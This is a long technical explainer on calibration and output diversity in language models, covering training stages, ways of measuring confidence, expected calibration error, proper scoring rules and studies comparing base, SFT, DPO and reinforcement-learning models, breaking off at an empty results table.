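# Calibration and Diversity in Language Models: Modifying a Post-Trained Model or Starting from a Broader Base

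## Training stages, calibration and diversity: what the terms mean

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next in a text. To write an answer, software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probabilities are therefore relevant both to how far a user should trust a particular answer and to how much the answers vary when many people ask the same question.

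Developers train assistants in several stages, and the later stages change the probabilities the model learned in the earlier ones. A developer who wants a model with trustworthy uncertainty estimates can modify the finished assistant, retrain from an earlier version of the same model, or train a new model from scratch. Comparing these options requires precise terms, because "calibration" and "diversity" each cover several measurements, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

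### From random weights to a deployed assistant

A language model's weights are the numbers that determine its predictions, and they start out random. During pretraining, an algorithm adjusts them over trillions of tokens of web pages, academic papers and code so that the model gives more probability to the token that actually came next. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), with 7 and 32 billion weights. Pretraining covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and midtraining added another 100 billion, selected to improve mathematics, code and general-knowledge question answering. A stage on long documents then completed the base model, the term for a model that has only learned to predict text.

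A base model continues documents, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam. OpenAI's 2023 announcement, *GPT-4*, notes that the base version of that model "requires prompt engineering to even know that it should answer the questions". Post-training, which is all the training after the base model, addresses this. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model still learns to predict tokens, but in example responses. Preference tuning makes the model more likely to give responses that people like. One method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a separate reward model to score responses as human raters would, then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. Another, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a reward model. In reinforcement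 learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) takes OLMo 2 1B, a small previous-generation model from AI2, through the same sequence of training stages and lists where each one begins.

| Stage | Starts from | Data | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midtraining | End of pretraining | Selected documents | Predict each token (cross-entropy) |
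| SFT | End of midtraining | Example conversations | Predict the assistant's tokens (cross-entropy) |
| DPO | Final SFT model | Pairs of responses | Favour the preferred response over the rejected one |
| RLVR, two rounds | Final DPO model, then the first round's result | Problems with checkable answers | Earn the checking program's reward, with a small penalty for moving away from a reference model |

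The reference model in the last row is the starting model, and training penalises departures from it. The penalty uses the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Midtraining and SFT share an objective but use different text. DPO and RLVR have different objectives, which matters for calibration.

The possible starting points, from earliest to latest, are random weights, the base model before midtraining, the base model after midtraining, the SFT checkpoint (a copy of the model saved at that stage) and the fully post-trained model. They differ greatly in cost. Training Olmo 3 Think 32B, the version that writes out its reasoning, took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors, and Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million. The base model took about 47 of those days and post-training about nine. Starting from the base model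 instead of random weights therefore avoids most of the cost, although the nine days don't include the time needed to work out the post-training recipe.

The midtraining data for Olmo 3 include instructions and reasoning traces to prepare the model for post-training, so a "base model" after midtraining has already seen a good deal of assistant-like text. Comparing base and post-trained models may therefore understate the effect of assistant-style data. Base models are also not always available. Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen 3 32B, a strong open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has no released base version, so outside developers have only the finished model. Developers also don't have to follow the usual order of stages. The Olmo 3 team, for example, trained a variant called RL-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

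### Three ways to read a model's confidence

Confidence is the probability a model gives its answer, and researchers obtain it in different ways. The most direct is to read the token probabilities. On a multiple-choice question this means looking up the probability of "A", "B", "C" or "D" as the next token. For a longer answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the probabilities of successive tokens multiply:

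$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Long answers thus receive tiny probabilities regardless of quality, so researchers often take the $T$-th root to compare answers of different lengths. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) avoids the problem by showing the model a proposed answer, asking whether it is true or false, and reading the probability of the token for "true".

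A second method is to ask the same question repeatedly and count how often the answers agree. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) does this with ten samples per question on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, so that an answer appearing seven times gets a confidence of 0.7. The count depends on the sampling temperature, a setting $T$ that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw:

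$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At temperature $T=1$, the software samples from the model's unmodified probabilities. If these are 60, 30 and 10 per cent for three answers, $T=0.5$ changes them to about 78, 20 and 2 per cent. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of the most likely answer approaches 100 per cent.

The remaining method is to have the model write a number, such as "80% sure". This does not require access to the token probabilities, and it is the only sign of confidence a chat user sees apart from hedging and refusals. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that for ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 2, stated numbers were generally better calibrated than token probabilities, often with less than half the error, when the prompt asked for several candidate answers first and the experimenters then rescaled the numbers. More recent results favor token probabilities.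 Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, report that Llama 3.1 8B in its chat format had a calibration error of 0.17 from token probabilities and 0.51 from stated percentages. Their test was different, however. They asked for a percentage on each of four options in turn, three of them wrong, and a model that writes a high number beside any answer will do very badly on that. A claim that a model "is calibrated" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers measured its confidence.

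### Calibration, and how to score it

A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are right. Answers at 70% confidence should be right 70% of the time. Calibration is a property of many answers, so no single answer can confirm or refute it.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

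$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 50 with confidence 0.9 and 50 with confidence 0.6. Of the first 50, 40 are right, so accuracy is 0.8, which is 0.1 below the confidence. Of the other 50, 30 are right, so accuracy is 0.6 and equals the confidence. Each group contains half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

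A known weakness of ECE is that a model can push it towards zero by always giving the average accuracy as its confidence, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. In the example, 70 of the 100 answers are right, so a model that attached 0.7 to every answer would have an ECE of 0, but its confidence would not help a user decide which answers to check. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of predictions in ten bins and count only the most likely option, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues use ten bins of equal width and count all four options, so their figures are not directly comparable.

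Proper scoring rules avoid the first of these problems. A scoring rule is proper if the best expected score comes from stating the true probability. The two common ones are the log loss, which is $-\ln p$ for the probability $p$ that the model gave to what actually happened, and the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better for both. If an answer is right with true probability $q$ and the model says $p$, the expected Brier score is

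$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The last term does not depend on $p$, and the squared term is zero only at $p=q$, so their sum is smallest there. The expected log loss is also smallest at $p=q$. With $q=0.7$, it is 0.61 for a stated probability of 0.7, 0.76 for 0.9, and 0.69 for 0.5. By contrast, a reward of one point for each correct answer depends only on which answer the model gives. A model that puts probability 0.7 on the right answer and one that puts 0.99 on it receive the same reward if each gives its most probable answer.

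On the 100 answers above, the original model has a Brier score of 0.205. The model that always says 0.7 scores 0.210, slightly worse despite its perfect ECE. If the original model lowered its 0.9 to 0.8, its actual accuracy on those answers, it would score 0.200. The Brier score therefore improves both when confidence matches accuracy and when it separates good answers from doubtful ones.

Pretraining, midtraining and SFT minimize cross-entropy, which is the log loss averaged over tokens. These stages therefore train with a proper scoring rule, at least at the token level, while preference tuning and RLVR in their usual forms do not.

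### One question, several kinds of success

Most studies of calibration examine a model's confidence in its top answer, or at least in individual answers. Output diversity is how much a model's answers to one prompt differ, in wording or in meaning. A third property is how the model spreads probability over all possible answers, which is the most demanding to get right because every probability has to be correct.

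The table compares five models on a survey question with three possible replies, which 60%, 30% and 10% of people choose. The "right" answer is the reply of a randomly chosen person. Calibration needs many answers, so the example assumes many questions with this pattern. The chance that two samples differ is a simple measure of diversity, and among the people surveyed it is 0.54. The expected log loss depends on the probabilities a model gives to all three replies, and its lowest possible value is 0.90.

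| Model's probabilities for A / B / C | Confidence in A (true frequency 0.60) | Chance that two samples differ | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| 60 / 10 / 30 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 1.12 |
| 60 / 40 / 0 | 0.60 | 0.48 | infinite |
| 34 / 33 / 33 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 1.09 |
| 90 / 8 / 2 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 1.21 |

The 60/10/30 model has a perfectly calibrated top answer and exactly the right amount of diversity, but it swaps the probabilities of the two minority opinions. The 60/40/0 model is also calibrated on its top answer, but it will never produce a reply that one person in ten gives. Here, "narrowing" means losing probability on valid alternatives compared with the base model, and checking only the top answer will not detect it. The nearly uniform model is the most diverse of the five and is badly underconfident. A sixth model that always answered A and said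 it was 60% sure would have calibrated stated confidence but no diversity.

Changing the temperature can correct some of these faults. Raising it to 2.5 turns 90/8/2 into roughly 63/24/14, which is close to the true distribution. It cannot correct 60/10/30, because changing the temperature never changes the order of the answers, and it cannot restore an answer whose probability is zero.

### Ignorance and many valid answers

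A model unsure of a treaty's date could also assign probabilities of 60/30/10 to three possible years. Only one year is right, so more training or access to an encyclopedia should shift probability towards it. In the survey, the spread comes from real differences among respondents, so a model that learned more about them as a group should keep it. A request for a story has countless acceptable responses and no exact frequencies to match, so variety matters but calibration hardly applies.

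Statisticians call reducible uncertainty epistemic and irreducible uncertainty aleatoric. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that standard calibration metrics do not distinguish between them, and they recommend retrieval or further training for epistemic uncertainty and abstention for aleatoric. Abstention makes sense when a question is ambiguous, but it would be an odd response to a request for a story. In a survey simulation, the useful output is the distribution of answers.

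Confusing the two kinds of spread also leads to measurement mistakes. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict whether they could answer a question, using the share of 30 sampled answers that were correct as the target. In a footnote, they credit Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher, with a problem case in which the model is asked to name a composite integer between 1 and 100. A model that picks integers at random will be right about 75% of the time and will seem to know a good deal. On the same question, a confidence score based on agreement between samples can be far too low. A model that knew all 74 composite numbers in the range and chose evenly among them would rarely repeat an answer, so its score would be near 1% even though every answer was correct.

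A model also divides token probability among different wordings of the same answer. Asked who the first US president was, it splits the probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Kadavath and colleagues avoided this by showing the model lettered options, and later studies group the answers by meaning.

A training method that rewards a model for concentrating on one answer may help with the treaty but hurt with the survey, and developers usually want one model for both.

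### How the question arose

Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic provided much of the early evidence that base models can be calibrated. They tested models with 800 million to 52 billion weights, trained only to predict text. The tests were all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG Bench, a large collaborative collection of tests; MMLU, a set of exam-style questions from 57 subjects; and TruthfulQA, which draws on common misconceptions. The largest models were well calibrated on all of these when the prompt showed lettered answer options. Calibration improved with model size in almost every case, and also when the prompt contained a few worked examples.

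The result depended on the format. When the experimenters replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely. Putting five or even twenty examples in the prompt did not fix this. The experimenters suggest that ordinary multiple choice only requires a model to compare concrete options, which is easier than judging whether any of them is right.

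In what they call a quick experiment, Kadavath and colleagues also tested an RLHF model made from the same base models. It seemed very miscalibrated, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three different evaluations. This suggests that RLHF had mostly sharpened the probabilities uniformly and left their order fairly sound, much as in the 90/8/2 example. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might damage calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

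The best-known evidence came the next year, in the technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI plotted confidence against accuracy on a subset of MMLU, using the probabilities the model gave the four answer letters as its confidence. The ECE was 0.007 for the base model, which is almost perfect, and 0.074 after post-training. OpenAI wrote that its "current post-training process" had reduced calibration, which leaves open whether another process would. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reprints the plots and calls calibration a natural consequence of the cross-entropy objective. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) also reprints them, but cautions that they concern a multiple-choice test and not the text a model generates freely. The plots do not measure diversity either.

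Reporting calibration, as OpenAI had done, did not become standard practice. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent model families or releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Olmo 3, and found that none reported calibration. Much of the later evidence therefore comes from outside researchers working with open models.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues extended the GPT-4 finding by comparing base and instruction-tuned versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU. Post-training raised both accuracy and calibration error in every pair. With the same plain prompt, the average ECE was 0.06 for the base models and 0.19 for the post-trained ones. Putting the question in the chat format, which marks user and assistant turns, raised the post-trained average to 0.22, so most of the increase came from the training rather than the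 format. The increase varied widely between models, with ECE rising from 0.06 to 0.11 in Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.06 to 0.42 in Gemma 3 4B.

Other work has qualified it, chiefly by showing that different post-training methods affect calibration differently. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), which measures calibration over meanings instead of tokens, compares three versions of Mistral-7B. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT versions were better calibrated. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* reports mixed results. In one pair of models, SFT followed by reinforcement learning lowered the ECE from 0.146 to 0.12. Reinforcement learning alone raised it by 0.042 in another pair, and SFT alone raised it by 0.015 and 0.073 in two more. These pairs come from different developers with different data, so the comparison cannot isolate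 the effect of the training recipe, but it does show that SFT can harm calibration.

Further training may also reverse the damage without a return to the base model. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) applies more SFT to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model whose final training stage was reinforcement learning. The resulting model had an average ECE of 0.034 across seven benchmarks. Its training data covered the same tasks, so the experiment is good evidence that SFT can repair calibration on familiar kinds of question, but much weaker evidence that it can do so on other kinds.

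## Why base models are calibrated on short answers and preference-tuned ones often are not

OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 showed calibration for the probability of a single answer letter. Most questions have no lettered options, and a model can phrase the same answer in many ways, so good calibration over letters doesn't show that a model's confidence in an ordinary answer is reliable. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (November 2025), by Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple, tests whether that confidence is reliable in base and post-trained models, and proposes an explanation of why pretraining should produce calibrated answers. The explanation matters for choosing a starting model because it depends on the loss that training minimizes, not directly on how capable the model is.

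### Confidence in a meaning

Nakkiran and colleagues add up the probabilities of all strings with the same meaning, such as "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" when the question is the capital of Australia. If $B_x(z)$ is the meaning of answer $z$ to question $x$, the model's probability for meaning $k$ is

$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z:\,B_x(z)=k} p(z \mid x)$$

The most probable meaning counts as the model's answer, and its probability is the semantic confidence. A model is semantically calibrated if, among the questions where this confidence is 70%, the most probable meaning is right 70% of the time. *Semantic-Level Confidence Calibration of Language Models via Temperature Scaling* (Lamb et al., 2025) had already used an essentially equivalent measure.

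There are too many possible strings to sum over, so the Apple team estimated the probabilities by sampling. For each question they drew 50 answers at temperature 1, reduced each one to a short standard form and grouped the forms by meaning. They compared math answers by their final numbers or formulas and used another language model to judge whether two trivia answers agreed. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Canberra, the confidence is 0.7. The standard error at that level is about 0.065 with 50 samples, so the estimate for any single question is rough, but most of the evaluations cover thousands of questions.

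The team measured miscalibration with a smoothed version of ECE, which averages over neighbouring confidence levels instead of sorting answers into bins. Its values are on the same scale as ordinary ECE values but only roughly comparable to them.

### An improvement that pretraining should find

Suppose a base model has a semantic confidence of 70% on a group of questions, but only 60% of its answers to them are right. Treating all the other answers as one alternative, its expected log loss is

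$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 \approx 0.696 \text{ nats}$$

where a nat is the unit of log loss when the logarithm is natural. If the model lowered its confidence to 60%, the loss would fall:

$$-0.6\ln 0.6 - 0.4\ln 0.4 \approx 0.673 \text{ nats}$$

To make the change, the model could multiply the probability of every string that expresses its top answer by about 0.643, then rescale all probabilities to sum to one. The multiplication lowers the top answer from 0.70 to 0.45 and leaves the alternatives at a combined 0.30, so rescaling brings the top answer to 0.45/0.75, or 0.60. The different wordings of each answer keep their relative probabilities, so the log loss on the complete text, which pretraining minimizes, also falls by the full 0.023 nats per question. The model could therefore predict text better without learning any new facts.

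Theorem 7 of the paper makes this precise. It considers every reweighting of this kind, in which a function $\tau$ of the confidence $c$ sets a multiplier $e^{\tau(c)}$ for all strings that express the top answer. The theorem says that a model is perfectly calibrated on its top answers if and only if no such reweighting lowers its expected log loss. The reason is fairly simple. As the model takes a small step in the direction $\tau$, its loss changes at the rate

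$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\tau(c)\,(c-a)\bigr]$$

where $a$ is 1 if the top answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In the example, $c-a$ averages 0.1, so a negative $\tau$ reduces the loss. The rate is zero for every possible $\tau$ only if accuracy equals confidence at each level, which is the definition of calibration. The loss is also convex in the size of the step, so if small steps don't help, large ones don't either.

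Nakkiran and colleagues prove this step in full, for any model, any set of questions and any way of grouping the answers. They also prove an approximate version, in which the amount by which the loss could still be reduced limits the square of the calibration error. Small errors therefore add very little to the loss. In the example, a gap of ten percentage points adds 0.023 nats, while confidence of 61% with accuracy of 60% adds only about 0.0002. Pretraining thus puts little pressure on a model to remove the last point or two of error.

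Pretraining does not reach the lowest possible loss, so some improvements always remain, but the Apple team next assume that none of them would be easy for the model to learn. They take this idea from Błasiok and colleagues, who proved a weaker result. Roughly, if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, then the best network in a family of slightly larger ones has little to gain from those adjustments. Actual training does not search for the best network in a family, so the theorem makes the assumption plausible but does not prove it.

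The assumption also fits a difference between language models and image classifiers, which are sometimes severely overconfident. Developers of classifiers care mostly about accuracy, and often keep training after the log loss on unseen images has started to rise. Developers of language models monitor the log loss and stop training before it rises.

### Why the model has to foresee its answer

What remains is to explain which reweightings are easy to learn. A language model writes one token at a time, so it can only make "Canberra" less likely by changing the probabilities of individual tokens, including early ones that don't mention Canberra. Let $g_i$ be the chance that the finished answer will have the top meaning, given the question and the text up to and including token $i$. Nakkiran and colleagues show that the reweighted model must choose its next token according to

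$$\tilde p(z_i \mid x, z_{<i}) \;\propto\; p(z_i \mid x, z_{<i})\,\bigl[\,1 + (e^{\tau}-1)\,g_i\,\bigr]$$

The table applies this to the model with 70% confidence in Canberra, assuming it opens its answer in one of three ways.

| First token | Original probability | Chance of ending with Canberra | Multiplier | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.50 | 1 | 0.643 | 0.429 |
| "Sydney" | 0.20 | 0 | 1 | 0.267 |
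| "It's" | 0.30 | 0.667 | 0.762 | 0.305 |

After "It's", the same rule lowers the chance of "Canberra" from 67% to 56%. The total probability of Canberra is then 0.429 + 0.305 × 0.56, or 0.60, as intended.

To do this, the model needs to predict its overall confidence before it writes anything, and where an opening such as "It's" is likely to lead. It does not need to identify the correct answer. The paper proves that, given these predictions, a small circuit on top of the model could compute the new token probabilities. It conjectures, but does not prove, that training will learn such an adjustment whenever the predictions are easy.

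The experiments use a simpler version of the condition, which predicts that a base model should be calibrated on a set of questions if it can easily learn to predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. This should hold for trivia and for math questions that the model answers immediately. It should fail when the model reasons at length first, because the answer then depends on the reasoning. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning train with other losses, and although they might preserve calibration, the theory gives no reason to expect it.

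### What 650 evaluations showed

The team ran over 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, mostly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. The mathematics questions came from GSM8K, which contains school problems, and OpenMathInstruct-2, which is mostly competition-level. The factual questions came from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, whose developers chose questions that were hard for earlier OpenAI models. The prompts asked for a word or phrase, a full sentence or, in mathematics only, a chain of thought followed by an answer.

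Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. The five Qwen3 base models, for example, had calibration errors of about 0.04 or less on OpenMathInstruct-2 in both short styles. Asking for a sentence instead of a word made little difference, even though the experimenters deliberately varied the sentence structure in their examples. This supports the idea that base models are calibrated on the meaning of their answers, even when the wording changes.

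Nakkiran and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error when base models answered directly. They used accuracy as a stand-in for scale because developers often don't disclose how they trained their models. Even models with under a billion weights were well calibrated. A weak model can be calibrated if its answers vary widely on questions it can't answer, because its most common answer then makes up a small share of its responses. Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration improved with size, but they tested questions with lettered options, and only larger models may be able to read that format correctly.

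Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. But some of the largest calibration errors probably occurred because models didn't follow the answer format or the software failed to extract their answers. On OpenMathInstruct-2, each of the six post-trained Qwen3 models had an error between 0.88 and 0.97 in one of the three response styles. An overconfident model can have an error of 0.9 only if it is nearly certain of its answers and at least 90% of them are wrong. For models of this quality, that seems less likely than a formatting or extraction failure. The general pattern doesn't depend on these cases, but they are a reason for some caution about averages over all post-trained models.

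To test the proposed mechanism more directly, the team trained LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapters on Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes. A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. Using 50 sampled answers per question, the team trained each adapter to read a GSM8K question and immediately produce answers with the same frequencies as the original model. They then measured the KL divergence between the model's actual answer distribution and the adapter's prediction on 2,000 held-out questions.

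Where the adapter predicted the distribution well, the original model was also well calibrated. The poor predictions and large calibration errors came from the chain-of-thought runs and from the smallest model answering in sentences. The adapter's training didn't use the correct answers, so the test predicts calibration without checking whether the model is right. The results are consistent with the mechanism, but there are only 15 data points, from one model family and one dataset. Much of the correlation also comes from the contrast between chain of thought and direct answers, which could have other explanations.

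### The same starting model with different objectives

Comparing a company's base model with its finished assistant can't show which training stage worsened calibration. The Apple team's three Mistral-7B models are more informative because they share an ancestry. They are the base model, a version with SFT from the Zephyr project, and a Zephyr version with SFT followed by DPO. The SFT model, trained with log loss like the base model, was better calibrated than the DPO model.

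Both Zephyr models began from the same base, so the starting point cannot explain the difference between them. The objective probably can. DPO also minimizes a log loss, but the loss concerns which of two responses a rater prefers. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, it is

$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

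where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, $\sigma$ converts a number into a probability and $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to the reference. Suppose the reference model gives two answers 50% each, and raters prefer the first in 60% of comparisons. The loss is lowest when the expression inside $\sigma$ also implies a 60% preference, which requires the odds between the two answers to change by a factor of $(0.6/0.4)^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is about 58, and the first answer's probability rises from 50% to 98%. The model now predicts the raters perfectly. If the first answer is right 60% of the time, however, its own confidence is far too high. Real training rarely fits the preferences this exactly, so the effect will usually be smaller. Reinforcement learning on a reward has no term for matching frequencies either.

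The Zephyr comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the training objective, because the DPO model also received extra training on different data. *Know When You're Wrong*, the Amazon paper whose SFT result suggested that further training can repair calibration, comes closer. It trained three copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on identical data for 1,600 steps each, one with SFT, one with DPO, and one with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same question. The paper measured confidence from the probabilities of class labels, or from the probability of "Yes" when the model was asked whether its own answer was correct. The table gives averages over seven benchmarks. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

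| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct at the start | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

With the same data and the same starting model, only SFT came close to calibration. GRPO and DPO also slightly lowered the ECE, so the result does not show that they caused the miscalibration. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment tests which objective repairs miscalibration. The paper attributes the small improvements to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy in an overconfident model even if its confidence stays the same. This roughly fits the GRPO results, where accuracy rose by 2.4 points and ECE fell by 2.8. With DPO, accuracy rose by 3.1 points and ECE fell by 4.6, so higher accuracy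 explains only about two-thirds of the drop.

The practical difference was large when the team used confidence to decide whether a model should look up documents before answering trivia questions. As they raised the confidence threshold for a lookup from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions that triggered one rose only from 25% to 31% in the original model, because most of its confidences were close to 0 or 1. In the SFT model, the share rose from 1.6% to 83.5%, so a developer could use the threshold to control how often the model searched.

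*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) compared models from five providers on four multiple-choice datasets. It found similarly extreme probabilities in many of the instruction-tuned models, which put nearly all their probability on one letter for almost every question. Mistral's models were a notable exception. The paper calls this pattern of extreme probabilities polarization and distinguishes it from overconfidence, because confidence that barely varies can't be used to decide which answers to check, even if the model's ECE is low.

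Polarization also limits simple repairs such as changing the temperature, which helps only if the scores still tend to rank right answers above wrong ones. Kadavath and colleagues' early RLHF model evidently met this condition, and Lamb et al. report that a single well-chosen temperature improves semantic calibration on question answering. Extreme confidences can also keep a useful order, as with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has an AUROC of 0.806.

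Log loss does not guarantee calibration after SFT. It pushes the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its training examples, which helps only if those examples resemble the questions users will ask. SFT datasets are also much smaller than pretraining corpora, and repeated passes over them could make the model's loss on new text start to rise, as happens with image classifiers. Either problem might explain why two of the SFT models in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* became less calibrated, although nobody has tested this. In the abstract of *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran and colleagues first wrote that "RL instruction-tuning" breaks calibration, but the ICLR 2026 version refers to "instruction-tuning procedures". The broader phrase covers DPO, which is not strictly reinforcement learning, but the Zephyr SFT model is a reason not to apply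 the claim to every form of instruction tuning.

### Why reasoning made base models underconfident

The base models were poorly calibrated only when they used chain of thought. On mathematics, they were calibrated when they answered immediately but underconfident when they reasoned first.

Suppose a model works through the same problem 50 times. It answers 42 in 30 of the attempts, and in the other 20 it makes mistakes that lead to many different wrong answers. The most common answer, 42, therefore has a semantic confidence of 0.6. On GSM8K, the most common answer was nearly always right even when its share was modest. A model that behaves like this on every problem has 60% confidence and almost 100% accuracy, so its calibration error is nearly 0.4.

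Under the proposed mechanism, pretraining doesn't correct this because the model can't predict its answer early enough. It would have to raise the probability of solutions that end in 42, starting with the first words of the reasoning. At that point it can't predict which solutions will end in 42, because the answer depends on the extra computation that makes reasoning useful. It therefore multiplies the probability of every opening by about the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. Later the model can predict the answer, but by then the reasoning already written has largely determined it.

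Whether a confidence score is faulty depends on how the developer uses it. If the most common answer is right, its share of the samples is also the share of attempts that are right. A confidence of 0.6 is therefore accurate for a user who sees a single solution, but it seriously underestimates the chance that a vote among 50 solutions is right.

Post-trained models that used chain of thought were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2. Müller and colleagues got more encouraging results when they measured confidence by agreement among ten samples. They collected 685,000 long answers to science and mathematics questions from instruction-tuned and reasoning models, averaging from 286 tokens on the easiest dataset to 2,403 on the hardest. Higher agreement went with higher accuracy across model families and datasets. The other methods they tried, including asking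 the model to state its confidence as a percentage or to say whether its answer was true, worked much worse.

The two papers conflict less than they appear to. Müller and colleagues summarize many of their results by the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which would be perfect even for a model whose accuracy was always 20 points above its confidence. On multiple-choice questions, they also had the models judge each option separately as right or wrong, which is easier than producing an answer. They left base models out of this experiment because those models followed the long-form tasks poorly, so they did not test the underconfidence that Nakkiran and colleagues found. Their results indicate that agreement between samples can be a useful signal even where the theory doesn't predict calibration. Token probabilities after reasoning were less consistent and varied by provider.

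### How far the base model result extends

Strictly, the argument applies only to questions from the distribution on which the model trained. Nakkiran and colleagues extend it to ordinary benchmarks by assuming that pretraining data are broad enough to include something similar. They would not be surprised by miscalibration on TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions that invite common misconceptions. If most web pages repeat a false belief, a model that predicts web pages well will be confident in it. Kadavath and colleagues, however, found their largest base models well calibrated on TruthfulQA, though the models chose from lettered options.

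A model could also be calibrated over its whole training distribution without being calibrated on any part of it. If it were ten points overconfident on trivia and ten points underconfident on arithmetic, the errors could cancel in the average. To rule this out, the theory must also assume that the model can easily tell the kinds of question apart. That is a safe assumption for trivia and arithmetic, but less safe when, for example, the popular answer is reliable for some medical questions and unreliable for others that look similar. Users would particularly want to be able to trust the model's confidence in such cases.

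The good results describe base models with carefully built prompts, in which five worked examples in the required style preceded every question. Kadavath and colleagues had found that such examples help calibration. Even then, some models, especially Qwen models, began to reason when the prompt asked for a single word, and the experimenters discarded mathematics responses with more than 15 characters before the first line break. Anyone deploying a base model would need a similar filter and would have to sample repeatedly for each question to estimate the model's confidence.

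The theorem and the measurements concern only the top answer, which is their most important restriction for output diversity. The 60/10/30 model in the earlier survey example would pass the test. Theorem 7 has a counterpart for the full distribution, in which the reweighting may change every answer's probability depending on all the others. There are far too many such reweightings for a model to learn from a realistic amount of text, so the assumption that pretraining finds every easy improvement no longer helps. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore do not expect full calibration in general, though they think some intermediate forms may hold. Their results are good evidence that a base model's confidence in a short factual answer is usable, but much weaker evidence that its probabilities for the second and third most likely answers are right, as a survey simulation or a varied set of suggestions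 would require.

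## Confident errors on factual questions, and correcting them with the base model

Suppose a developer shows users every answer above some confidence threshold and sends the rest to a human reviewer. The reviewer can catch a wrong answer at 40% confidence, but one at 97% goes straight to the user. ECE averages over all answers, so it doesn't show how many high-confidence errors a model makes.

### Counting errors above 95% confidence

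Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, counted these errors in five pairs of models with 7 to 14 billion weights, each pair a base model and its post-trained version. They used 22,267 factual questions, 9,758 from TriviaQA and 12,509 from PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure people, places and works. The models always chose the most probable next token. An answer's confidence was the geometric mean of its token probabilities, and a high-confidence error was a wrong answer with a confidence of at least 0.95.

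| Model | High-confidence errors, base → post-trained | Share of answers above 0.95 that were wrong | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
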